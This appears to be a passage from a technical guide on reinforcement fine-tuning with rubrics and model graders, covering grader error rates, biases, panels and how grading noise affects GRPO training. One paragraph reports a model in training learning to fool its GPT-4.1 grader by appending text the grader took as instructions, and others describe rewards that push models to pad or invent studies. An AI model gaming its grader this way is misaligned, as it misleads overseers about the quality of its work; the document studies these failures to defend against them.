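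It is unclear how far the improvement would carry over to a different business. Microsoft's announcement said the test covered different domains from the training tasks, but the documentation published with the code says both come from the same workflow domains. The training tasks are not public, so outsiders can't check which description is correct.

### Comparing answers with a key

Exact match works well for the Copernicus verdicts, because there are only three. It works badly when experts phrase the same answer differently. In OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a model reads a description of a patient and answers a question in one phrase. Exact match rejects "gallstone ileus" because the key spells it "gall stone ileus". OpenAI therefore combined exact match, with a weight of 15%, and a similarity score based on shared words and letters, with a weight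 of 85%. OpenAI published the first three scores below, and the two for gout come from applying its formula:

| Answer key | Model's answer | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Gall stone ileus | Gallstone ileus | 0.82 |
| Pituitary adenoma | Hypopituitarism | 0.48 |
| Hippocampus | Amygdala | 0.18 |
| Gout | Gouty arthritis | 0.36 |
| Gout | Gout or pseudogout or sepsis | 0.85 |

"Gouty arthritis", which OpenAI considers at least partly acceptable, scores lower than the wrong answer "hypopituitarism", which shares many letters with the key. The list of three diagnoses scores highest because this similarity measure gives full marks to any answer that contains all the words in the key. Training on this reward could teach a model to list every plausible diagnosis. Similarity scores are useful for allowing for spelling differences, but a list of accepted synonyms in the key is safer for differences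 in wording.

A model grader can compare meanings instead. For a global law firm, Chan and colleagues used about 4,000 questions and answers on 30 contracts, all checked by practising lawyers. GPT-4.1 received the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and judged whether the two answers meant the same thing. The trained model reached 83.6% accuracy, compared with 79.6% for the best untrained one. On questions that the contract couldn't answer, it invented an answer 21% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5. The results come from a vendor that sells such training.

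The researchers first cleaned the answer key by removing about 500 training questions with missing data, wrong labels or disagreement among the lawyers, which left 2,750. After 1,000 steps, a small model trained on the full set was 5% less accurate than one trained on the cleaned set.

During training, the model also learned to deceive the grader. It ended an answer with a separate paragraph stating that the user's question was unanswerable. GPT-4.1 treated that paragraph as part of its own instructions and gave a high reward, although the key listed five documents the answer should have named. Chan and colleagues rewrote the grader's prompt to guard against such insertions and limited the length of answers. A company that uses a model grader should clearly mark the start and end of the answer and tell the grader to ignore any instructions inside it.

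### Writing a rubric for open-ended work

Two good lawyers may comment on different clauses of the same contract, so an answer key is of limited use. In an April 2026 post, reprinted in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Reinforcement fine-tuning with LLM-as-a-judge*, AWS described a contract-review project for an unnamed legal company. It trained its Nova 2 Lite model to read a contract, compare it with guidelines and earlier contracts, and write comments on the risks, each with a recommended action.

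The model grader was gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It scored every comment from 1 to 5 on three questions: whether the comment quoted a real problem in the contract, whether the guidelines supported the objection, and whether the recommended action was clear. A contract's score was the average over all its comments.

The trained model scored 4.33 out of 5, higher than both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the figure comes from AWS, which sells both the model and the training, and a model grader awarded the scores. Only the best of each model's several comments counted. AWS says the trained model still did well when the researchers changed the grader's prompt, but gives no figure. It doesn't report any ratings by lawyers, so the result shows that the model learned to score well with this kind of grader, but not whether lawyers would find its comments more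 useful.

Lawyers also care whether the model missed a risk, which the rubric doesn't measure. A model that writes one excellent comment scores 5. If it adds three good comments that score 4 each, its average falls to 4.25. The reward therefore encourages the model to leave out useful comments, and a test that counts only the best comment wouldn't reveal this. The company could have lawyers list the main risks in each training contract and reward the model for the share it finds.

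One part of the rubric didn't need a model grader, because a program can search the contract for the quoted passage and reject the comment if the passage isn't there. The model grader then only has to judge whether the passage is a problem. AWS recommends using programs to check format, length, language and prohibited content before a model grader scores the answer.

An automated grader can also combine a rubric with program checks when an agent produces files. In an example from Thinking Machines, a program lists the files the agent created, changed or deleted, and a model grader applies each criterion to those changes and the agent's final answer. The reward is the share of criteria met.

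### Choosing the better of two answers

Experts who struggle to explain their decisions, like Bridgewater's investors, can still compare answers. The company can train a reward model on their choices or give those choices to a model grader as examples.

Comparisons measure only relative quality. Suppose a model grader compares every pair of four answers to a question, and the answers win three, two, one and none of their comparisons. If the reward is the number of wins, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These advantages are the same whether all four answers are excellent or all four invent company policy. If all four invent policy, training reinforces the most convincing invention.

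Comparing each answer with one written by an expert avoids this. If all four answers lose to the expert's, none gets a reward and the model learns nothing from them. This method also requires fewer comparisons. Comparing eight answers with each other takes 28, but comparing each with the expert's takes only eight. Once the model regularly beats the expert's answer, however, the comparison stops being informative and the company needs a better reference.

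### Pass or fail, or a scale

OpenAI grades the Copernicus explanations on five levels, with scored examples. AWS recommends pass-or-fail criteria, saying that the grades vary less than scores from 1 to 10, but it presents no measurements. Five levels with examples should be easier to apply consistently than ten levels without them. AWS itself used a scale of 1 to 5 in the contract project, though, despite its advice.

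A grading scale is unclear when one level covers different kinds of answers. OpenAI's description of 0.75 covers both small omissions and slight rewording that doesn't change the meaning, so a correct paraphrase can lose a quarter of the marks. The 0.5 level covers both missing details and speculation, although an invented security measure could do Copernicus far more harm than a missing detail.

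Pass or fail hides small variations in the grader's judgement unless the answer is close to the pass mark. There, the same answer may get 1 on one occasion and 0 on the next. A company can get some of the benefits of both methods by asking several yes-or-no questions and averaging the results. For Copernicus, these could be:

- Does the explanation support the verdict?
- Does it include the relevant fact from the policy, or state that the policy doesn't cover the question?
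- Is every claim in it supported by the policy?
- Would a customer understand it without reading the policy?

Four such questions produce the same five scores as OpenAI's scale, and the answers show why an explanation lost marks. The company still has to test the questions on its experts, who may disagree even on yes-or-no questions, as the HealthBench physicians did.

### Adding scores or multiplying them

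Because the verdict and the explanation each count for half of the Copernicus reward, a correct verdict with an invented explanation earns 0.5. A wrong verdict with a plausible explanation graded 0.75 earns 0.375. If Copernicus multiplied the two scores instead, both answers would earn nothing:

| Answer | Verdict | Explanation | Half of each | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, full explanation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
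| Right verdict, small omission | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Right verdict, invented explanation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict, plausible explanation | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict, correct explanation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The case in the bottom row can occur because the model grader in OpenAI's example receives only the explanation. If the model answers "yes" to the audit question and then explains that the policy doesn't mention audits, the grader can't detect the contradiction.

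Adding the verdict and explanation scores rewards an answer that gets only one of them right, while multiplying them rewards an answer only if both are at least partly right. The difference matters most on hard questions. Suppose the model answers a question four times. One answer has the right verdict with an invented explanation, one has the wrong verdict with an explanation graded 0.75, and two are wrong in every respect. With addition, GRPO assigns the first two answers advantages of +1.26 and +0.70, so it reinforces both. With multiplication, all four answers score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For security questionnaires, where customers may rely on the explanation, learning nothing is probably better than reinforcing those two answers.

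But multiplication leaves too little to learn from if the model almost never meets every criterion. Surge AI initially rewarded its agents only when they met every criterion. With four attempts at each task, one model earned a reward on just 16.8% of training tasks. When Surge AI instead rewarded the share of criteria met, the figure rose to 82.7%. Not all of those tasks were useful, since the model learns nothing from a task under GRPO if all four attempts meet the same share of criteria.

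Multiplication also compounds the grader's mistakes. If an answer must pass ten checks and each one wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, a perfect answer passes all ten only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$), assuming the mistakes are independent. A company should therefore multiply only by checks that are reliable and essential, such as not refunding the wrong customer, and average the rest.

The company also has to decide what reward an answer gets when the grader fails, for example because the model behind it is overloaded. AWS suggests a neutral 0.5, so that the training step can continue. But if the other three answers in a group of four have correctly scored 0, GRPO reinforces the ungraded one as strongly as if it had been right. It is safer to retry the grader and, if that fails, to leave the answer out. Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* reports such technical failures separately and never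 counts them as failed tasks. Failures that the model being trained can cause, such as the invalid tool calls at Cursor, should still count against it.

### Who writes and approves the criteria

Vendors generally recommend that experts and engineers write the criteria together. In Scale AI's *Training the Next Generation of Enterprise Agents*, for instance, the company's engineers design the reward with the customer's subject experts. The experts know what a good answer is, and the engineers turn that knowledge into prompts and code.

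This division of labour can leave important decisions to people who don't know the subject. An expert may approve every sentence of a rubric without realising that the engineers will average the scores over all comments, or that a wrong verdict can earn 0.5. Before training, the company should show its experts a dozen answers with their final rewards and ask whether the rewards rank them correctly. The person who approves the result should also have the authority to settle policy questions.

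Rubrics drafted by a language model tend to contain redundant criteria. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, examined an existing collection of model-written rubrics, most of which had at least seven criteria per question. When the researchers deleted some criteria at random and retrained a reward model, its accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell by at most 0.42 percentage points. Redundant criteria can skew the reward when it is an average of the scores on each criterion. If three of seven criteria amount to "the answer is well organised", organisation makes up 43% of the reward.

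Liu and colleagues got better rubrics by giving the drafting model two answers to the same question, one of which people had preferred. The model had to quote the passages that made the difference and write criteria based on them. The researchers then kept a rubric only if a model grader using it picked the preferred answer. Experts who can compare answers but can't write a rubric could use the same method. However, the criteria will also reflect any bad habits in the experts' choices, such as a preference for longer answers.

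A drafting model also can't draw on decisions that the company has never written down. Its draft may well require a security answer to be accurate and clear, but omit that Copernicus wants "needs review" whenever a certificate is more than a year old. Experts editing a polished draft may overlook what is missing, so they should first list the mistakes they most want to prevent, then compare the list with the draft.

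AWS also offers a model grader that writes new criteria for each prompt, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Evaluate generative AI models with an Amazon Nova rubric-based LLM judge*. This saves the company from writing rules by hand, but if the grader writes the criteria during training, nobody can approve them before they are used. A company can instead generate the criteria for each prompt in advance, have experts correct a sample, and use the saved criteria throughout the run.

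## Testing a model grader against people

A model grader may misread a criterion or base its grades on features that experts would ignore, even if experts approved the rubric. To find out how often the grades are wrong, a company has its experts and the grader grade the same answers and counts how often their grades differ.

### Counting false passes and false fails

1. Draw answers at random from the model that the company is going to train, using prompts that played no part in writing the rubric.
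2. Have at least two experts grade each answer without seeing the grader's verdict, and settle their disagreements to get adjudicated labels.
3. Run the grader with the same model version, instructions and settings as in training.
4. Count its mistakes on good answers and on bad answers separately.

Suppose the experts judge 200 answers and consider 160 good and 40 bad:

| | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
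|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 152 | 20 | 172 |
| Grader fails | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The grader is right about 152 of the 160 good answers and 20 of the 40 bad ones, so it agrees with the experts 86% of the time. It rejects 5% of good answers (its false fail rate) and accepts 50% of bad ones (its false pass rate). Agreement is high despite the false passes because most answers are good, and a grader that passed everything would still reach 80%. Kappa, at 0.51, is a better sign of the problem but doesn't show which kind of mistake is common.

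Both rates need confidence intervals. Here the 95% interval for the false fail rate is about 3% to 10%, but the interval for the false pass rate is wider, 35% to 65%, because the sample contains only 40 bad answers. To estimate the false pass rate to within 10 points, the company needs about 100 bad answers, which means grading 500 answers if the same share are bad.

A company may try to save time by having experts review a larger share of the answers that the grader failed, since more of those are bad. This distorts the rates unless the company corrects for it. Suppose the grader passes 860 of 1,000 answers and fails 140, and experts review 100 from each pile. They find about 12 bad answers among the passes and 71 among the fails. A direct count suggests that the grader passed 12 of 83 bad answers, a false pass rate of 14%. But each reviewed pass represents 8.6 answers and each reviewed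 fail only 1.4. The grader therefore passed about 103 bad answers and failed about 99, so the corrected rate is about 50%.

Errors on hard prompts are worth counting separately, because fewer of the answers are good. If only 10 of 100 answers are good, the same grader passes 9 or 10 good answers and 45 bad ones, so more than four-fifths of the answers it rewards are bad. The grader may also make errors more often on hard prompts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors in reinforcement learning. In one of those studies, a grader rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

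Published error rates are a poor substitute for the company's own test. Gupta and Joshi report that a model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on one set of mathematics problems. In another study, a learned reward model accepted only 2% of bad answers but rejected 39.2% of good ones. Error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. One grader rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones, presumably because stronger models make more convincing mistakes. As with the pilot for experts, the test answers should therefore come from the model in training, and the company has to repeat the test as that model improves.

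### Similar scores, different mistakes

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers examined whether a grader has to be expensive. They tested eight graders on 624 claims, each with a cited web page. The claims came from one long report on 25 subjects, and the researchers had deliberately falsified about 60% of the claims. For each claim, the grader judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. One false claim described the Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that describes it as infinite, so the page was relevant but didn't support the claim.

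The researchers ranked the graders by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a grader rejects good citations or accepts bad ones. On relevance, GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 0.908. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.866 and cost about 20 times as much per decision. On factual support, scores ranged from 0.649 to 0.750, and the confidence intervals of all eight graders overlapped.

Two of the cheap graders show why a combined score isn't enough to choose by. Their false pass rates below follow from the other figures in the paper:

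| Grader, on factual support | F1 | False pass rate | False fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | about 2% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | about 14% | 18% |

If used to assign rewards in training, GPT-OSS-120B would reject nearly half of the supported claims, which could teach a model to cite less. GPT-5.4-mini would reward one in seven unsupported claims. The better grader depends on whether the company would rather have missing citations or false ones.

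The ranking also changed on difficult cases. Leung and colleagues built their answer key by having six models vote on all 1,248 decisions. A person then checked the votes and settled the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed. On the disputed relevance decisions, GPT-5-mini stayed first at 0.832, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.700 to 0.420. On the disputed support decisions, GPT-5.4-mini rose to 0.780 and overtook Claude Opus 4.6, which fell from 0.750 to 0.672.

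Some of this reshuffling may be due to chance, since only 115 of the disputed decisions concerned support. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 were also among the six voters, which probably raised their scores on the undisputed cases and lowered them on the disputed ones. The result still supports trying cheap graders first, but a company should compare graders on its own borderline cases before choosing one.

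### Graders that repeat their mistakes

Running a grader several times on the same answers is an easy test because it needs no experts. It measures only whether the grader gives the same grades each time, which it can do even when those grades are wrong.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 graders on three public test sets. The small model Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts every time. It was also the most influenced by the order of the answers. When the researchers showed each pair in both orders, the answer in one position won about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased grader would have favoured neither. On JudgeBench, a test set where one answer is objectively correct, Qwen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was only 0.29. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875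 on the same questions, with almost no preference for either position.

Results on one test set poorly predicted results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 at matching people's preferences on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, but second to last on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of seven newer models to make the comparison even, so those models may do better in normal use.

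Their paper also shows why a buyer should ask which cases an agreement figure leaves out. On MT-Bench, the graders agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but much of it more likely comes from pairs that people called a tie, which the agreement figure excludes and kappa includes. If the three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) were equally common, 85% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.78.

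Graders that score one answer at a time can also be consistent without being correct. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers from 0 to 100. Two small models that run on a local computer, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, scored each answer three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers and Qwen for 92.3%, but their scores correlated with the people's average at only 0.275 and 0.340. The people's scores correlated with each other at 0.967, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the models' low correlations.

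Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average. A constant excess does no harm under GRPO, but ranking answers in the wrong order does. Llama's scores had a correlation with people's scores of 0.59 on factual questions and 0.03 on mathematics, so even this grader might be usable for part of a task. The answers came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and a company's model would produce quite different answers.

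### Features that sway the verdict

The false pass rate doesn't show which features of an answer cause the grader to pass it wrongly. To find out, a company can change one feature, leave the substance alone and grade the answer again. An expert should check that the edit hasn't changed the answer's meaning.

| Feature | Change | What a sound grader does |
|---|---|---|
| Order of presentation | Show the same two answers in both orders | Prefers the same answer |
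| Length | Add sentences that repeat earlier points | Gives no extra credit |
| The grader's own style | Have the grader's model and another model each reword the answer | Scores both versions alike |
| Confident tone | Add "clearly" and "without doubt" to wrong answers | Passes no more of them |
| Cited authority | Add an invented study to wrong answers | Passes no more of them |

For example, if the grader passes 20 of 40 bad answers as written and 26 after the company adds invented studies to them, its false pass rate rises from 50% to 65%. Training with this grader could then teach the model to invent studies.

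In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Feng, Wang and colleagues tested whether model graders gave consistent verdicts when the two answers in a pair were swapped. Across 1,120 pairs, the verdicts were inconsistent for 25% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3 4B and 76% with Llama 3 8B. In a larger test, inconsistency roughly tripled when all the answers came from one model instead of six models of different strength. RFT always compares answers from one model, so tests that compare answers from different models will overstate how consistent a grader is in RFT.

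Some of these reversals probably happen because the two answers are close in quality. Human raters in the same paper were also inconsistent, on up to a third of pairs. Having the grader write its own criteria before comparing the answers reduced inconsistency by 16%. A simpler remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, which doubles the number of comparisons. Graders that score each answer separately avoid the problem.

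Length bias may have become less serious. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 graders. But they used one set of instructions and compared pairs of answers, and a company's rubric may reward length indirectly, for instance by requiring a "thorough" explanation. Padding a few dozen answers and grading them again is an easy way to check.

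Feng and colleagues list a preference for the grader's own writing among the known biases of model graders. This bias does less harm in RFT than when a company uses the same grader to compare its trained model with a competitor's, because an equal bonus for everything the trained model writes cancels out under GRPO. Answers that most resemble the grader's writing still gain an advantage, which may gradually pull the model towards that style.

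*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports a test of how a confident tone affects graders, in which one of two answers was made more assertive. With the standard instructions, this shifted the outcome by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the grader. One alternative set of instructions reduced the shift to 2 points or less, while another increased it to between 8 and 14. A company that finds this bias should therefore try new instructions before replacing the grader.

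In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o compared answers labelled as coming from an expert with answers of unknown origin. Swapping the labels shifted its verdicts by 18 percentage points, or by 7 when the label was "human" instead of "expert". In a creative writing test, GPT-4o also favoured answers dated 2025 over answers dated 1950, with a shift of 16 points, compared with 4 for Gemini.

Citations inside an answer are harder to remove before grading than labels are. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes instructions for testing their effect on a grader. A model adds one or two invented citations and some academic jargon to a wrong answer without changing its claim, and makes the correct answer more casual and hesitant. A company should make these changes one at a time, because otherwise it can't tell which one led the grader to prefer the wrong answer. Citations can also mislead models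 outside grading. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on claims with and without citations and found that both real and invented citations increased the models' errors.

### Comparing the grader with one expert

Experts disagree with each other, so no grader can match all of them. It is more useful to compare the grader with a single expert, but many studies do this in a way that favours the grader. They compare the grader with a pooled label, such as the median of several people's grades, but compare people with each other individually. Pooling removes much of the individual raters' error, so the grader is tested against a label with less error than the ones people are tested against.

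A grader can look much better than the experts if it is compared with their majority while they are compared only with each other. Suppose six experts are each right about 80% of the time on pass-or-fail grades and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree 68% of the time. The majority of any five is right 94% of the time, so a grader that is also right 80% of the time agrees with that majority 77% of the time. The grader looks better than the experts, at 77% to 68%, though it is equally accurate. For a fair comparison, the company leaves out one expert and measures how often that expert agrees with the majority of the other five, which is also 77% of the time.

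He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this correction to three sets of human ratings of software work. Three people had rated each of 1,163 summaries of code, six had rated each of 400 messages describing changes to a program, and nine had rated the readability of each of 124 pieces of code. The researchers used the grader that had done best in each original study. These are three of their nine comparisons, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

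| What people and the grader rated | Grader and pooled label | People with each other | One person and the others' pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How readable the code is | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| How well a message explains why the code changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| How well a message describes what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

People came out ahead in all nine comparisons, although the difference in readability could be due to chance. On the first two tasks, the grader seems better than people only when the comparison is unfair.

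Testing a grader only on disputed items can also make it look better than it is. On the summaries whose completeness people disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the pooled label, while people's alpha with each other was close to zero. But the researchers chose those summaries because the raters disagreed, so the raters' agreement with each other was bound to be low. When He and colleagues put a person in the grader's place and selected items that the other raters disagreed about, that person's apparent lead was even larger than GPT-4-turbo's. A company can avoid this by having one group of experts identify the disputed answers and another group grade them.

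He and colleagues also tested three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and each beat the older grader in at most four of the nine comparisons. On readability, all three scored below 0.20, worse than the older Mistral Large. The researchers reused instructions written for the older graders, which may have lowered the newer models' scores. Even so, a company that upgrades its grader can't assume its grades will move closer to its experts'.

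### Whether a panel of graders helps

Having several graders vote can reduce errors, but like double labelling, it works well only if the graders make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine models from seven companies were worth only about two independent votes. Gupta and Joshi report this figure as applying to frontier graders, but some of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini, were well behind the frontier by then.

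The main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences. The graders decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli then calculated the number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of graders and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their mistakes, from 0 if the mistakes are unrelated to 1 if all the graders make the same ones. The average was 0.391, so nine graders were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

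The panel's vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader. Independent graders of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single grader beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. More complicated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since Claude and Gemini made the most similar mistakes of any pair.

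Some of these shared mistakes may be defensible readings, because people disagree about many of the sentence pairs. The models also received the technical terms "entailment" and "contradiction" instead of the plainer wording often used with crowdworkers, and they may all have understood the terms more strictly. But Kohli repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers that had a definite winner, and the panel was still worth only 1.99 votes. Both tests asked graders to choose from a few labels, so they could share more or fewer mistakes on long, open-ended work.

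The better consistency that Feng and colleagues found in some panels is therefore weak evidence that those panels are more accurate. The software study by He and colleagues included two systems that combine several judgements from one model, GPT-5.4-mini. Both were better than the newer single models at judging readability. But one of them, SE-Jury, had a negative alpha when judging whether summaries were concise, meaning its scores were further from people's than chance would produce.

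A panel can reduce false passes by requiring every grader to approve an answer. Two graders like the one in the first example, each with a false pass rate of 50% and a false fail rate of 5%, would both accept a bad answer only 25% of the time if their mistakes were independent. With a correlation of 0.39, they would both accept it about 35% of the time, and the panel's false fail rate would rise to about 8%. That may be a good trade, but a single grader with a false pass rate below 35% would be simpler and cheaper.

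Disagreement within a panel can also help a company decide where to use its experts. Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and 63% of the time when it wasn't. Experts could review the disputed answers first, but they should also check a random sample of the unanimous ones, because 9.1% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the graders had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

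### When a grader can replace a human rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison with one left-out expert into a formal test. At least three people grade the same 50 to 100 answers. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks, answer by answer, whether that person or the grader agrees better with the others. Because model grades cost less, the grader may do slightly worse than the person, within a margin the company sets. The grader passes if a statistical test shows that it is within that margin for at least half of the people.

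The allowance, which is how far the grader may trail an expert and still pass, can decide the result, so the company should set it before seeing the results. Suppose the grader does at least as well as the expert on 80 of 100 answers, and the expert does at least as well as the grader on 85. The grader is 5 points behind, but with so few answers the true gap could be about 15 points. It would therefore fail with an allowance of 10 points and pass with one of 20.

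A useless grader can also pass the basic version of the test when most answers are good. Suppose three experts each approve 80% of answers, and any two of them agree 80% of the time. A grader that approves every answer also agrees with each expert 80% of the time, so it would probably pass the test. Calderon and colleagues provide a variant for such unbalanced grades, which a company should use if its model already does fairly well.

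A newer test, from a group that includes the same three researchers, corrects for chance from the start. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of three human grades for each answer with the model's and calculates how much alpha changes. By default, disagreement (one minus alpha) may rise by no more than 10%. The grader that passes everything would raise it by nearly 40% and fail. The test needs at least three human grades for each answer, but different people can grade different answers, which suits a company whose experts share the work. About 100 answers are often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if the experts' own alpha is at least 0.2, because below that the experts agree too little for a grader to match them.

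Across 20 datasets, models passed in only 71 of 201 cases with the standard instructions, and in 95 when the researchers counted each model's best result from five ways of prompting. A company that tries several prompts should test the best one again on new answers, since it may have scored highest partly by luck.

Neither test limits how many bad answers the grader accepts. A grader may be as good as a typical rater when both are too lenient. Before it replaces a rater, it should therefore also meet these conditions, on answers that nobody used to adjust its instructions:

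- **Error rates:** The upper ends of the confidence intervals for false passes and false fails are within limits that the company set beforehand. Even if the grader accepts none of 40 bad answers, its true false pass rate could be almost 9%.
- **Hard cases:** The rates are also acceptable on difficult prompts and on answers that the experts found hard to judge.
- **Irrelevant features:** Extra length, confidence or citations don't make it accept more bad answers, and changing the order seldom changes its choice.

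The company can apply these conditions to each criterion separately. A grader might be reliable at checking whether Copernicus's policy supports an explanation but poor at judging whether a customer would understand it. In that case, the reward can use only the first criterion, and experts can check clarity on a sample of the trained model's answers.

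## How much grading error training can stand

A company that has measured how often its grader passes bad answers and fails good ones still has to decide whether those rates are low enough for training. Youden's index, written J, combines the two:

$$J = 1 - \text{false pass rate} - \text{false fail rate}$$

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that passes answers at random, or passes all of them, has a J of 0. If J is negative, bad answers pass more often than good ones.

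### Why the sign of J sets the direction of learning

With pass-or-fail grades, the average reward for a good answer is one minus the false fail rate, and the average reward for a bad answer is the false pass rate. J is the difference between these two averages. GRPO divides differences in reward by the standard deviation $\sigma$, so the average advantages of good and bad answers differ by:

$$\bar{A}_{\text{good}} - \bar{A}_{\text{bad}} = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

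Here $q$ is the share of all answers that pass. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this result and uses it to predict the course of training.

The grader in the earlier example accepted 50% of bad answers and rejected 5% of good ones, so its J is 0.45. If 20% of the model's answers are bad, it compares with a perfect grader as follows:

| | Grader in the example | Perfect grader |
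|---|---|---|
| Average reward for a good answer | 0.95 | 1 |
| Average reward for a bad answer | 0.50 | 0 |
| Share of answers that pass | 86% | 80% |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Average advantage of a good answer | +0.26 | +0.50 |
| Average advantage of a bad answer | −1.04 | −2.00 |
| Gap between them | 1.30 | 2.50 |

Training still favours good answers, but only about half as strongly. The same grader weakens training more on hard prompts. If 90% of the answers are bad, the gap is 0.90, compared with 3.33 for a perfect grader, so training favours good answers about a quarter as strongly.

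Rad and colleagues then calculate how the share of bad answers, $p$, changes as training goes on. In the simplest case, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad answer:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Every factor except J, including the step size $\eta$, is positive, so the direction of change depends only on the sign of J. If J is above zero, bad answers gradually disappear. If it is zero, their share stays the same on average, and if it is below zero, they take over. According to this model, a poor grader with a positive J slows learning but doesn't change the final result, so a company can make up for it with more training.

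### What random errors cost

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, with 10,239 Python programming problems. Unit tests, which run a program and check its results, provided nearly correct grades, and the researchers then flipped some of the grades at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 other problems at the first attempt. These are averages over five runs:

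| J | False pass rate | False fail rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed at a J of zero, as predicted. The runs stopped after two passes through the data, so they don't show that a poor grader eventually leads to the same result as a perfect one. By then, the two graders with a J of 0.3 had produced only 23% and 40% of the improvement that perfect grading did. A company that pays for a fixed number of training steps therefore ends up with a worse model if its grader is poor, even if longer training would have closed the gap.

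False passes did more harm than false fails at the same J. Rad and colleagues connect this to their calculation of how quickly the last errors disappear, but that calculation predicts the opposite, faster progress without false fails. It also applies to a model that is nearly always right, while the one in the experiment was nearly always wrong. The formula for the advantage gap fits the result better. When 12.8% of answers are good, the gap is 0.68 for the grader that makes only false passes and 1.56 for the one that makes only false fails. The actual difference in results was smaller, probably because a grader that rejects most good answers leaves many groups without a single pass, and the model learns nothing from those groups. By the same formula, false fails become the more harmful error once most answers are good, though the model in the experiment never reached that point.

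Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses. They trained the larger Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems, each with three unit tests, and measured the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems. For a randomly chosen share of groups, they reversed every test result. With correct grading, the model scored 89.0%. The score stayed within 1 point of that at error rates up to 20%. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%, and it dropped substantially at 40% and above. These estimates are imprecise; at a 20% error rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

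Reversing all the grades in a group reverses every advantage, so the model learns the opposite of what it should from that group. If this happens to 30% of groups, the other 70% outweigh them, and the average update keeps 40% of its strength. Errors in individual grades seem to be worse because they also change how the answers in a group rank. When Plesner and colleagues flipped 10% of results individually, either by answer or by test, the model finished 2 to 3 points below the one trained with correct grades, though they did only two runs of each kind.

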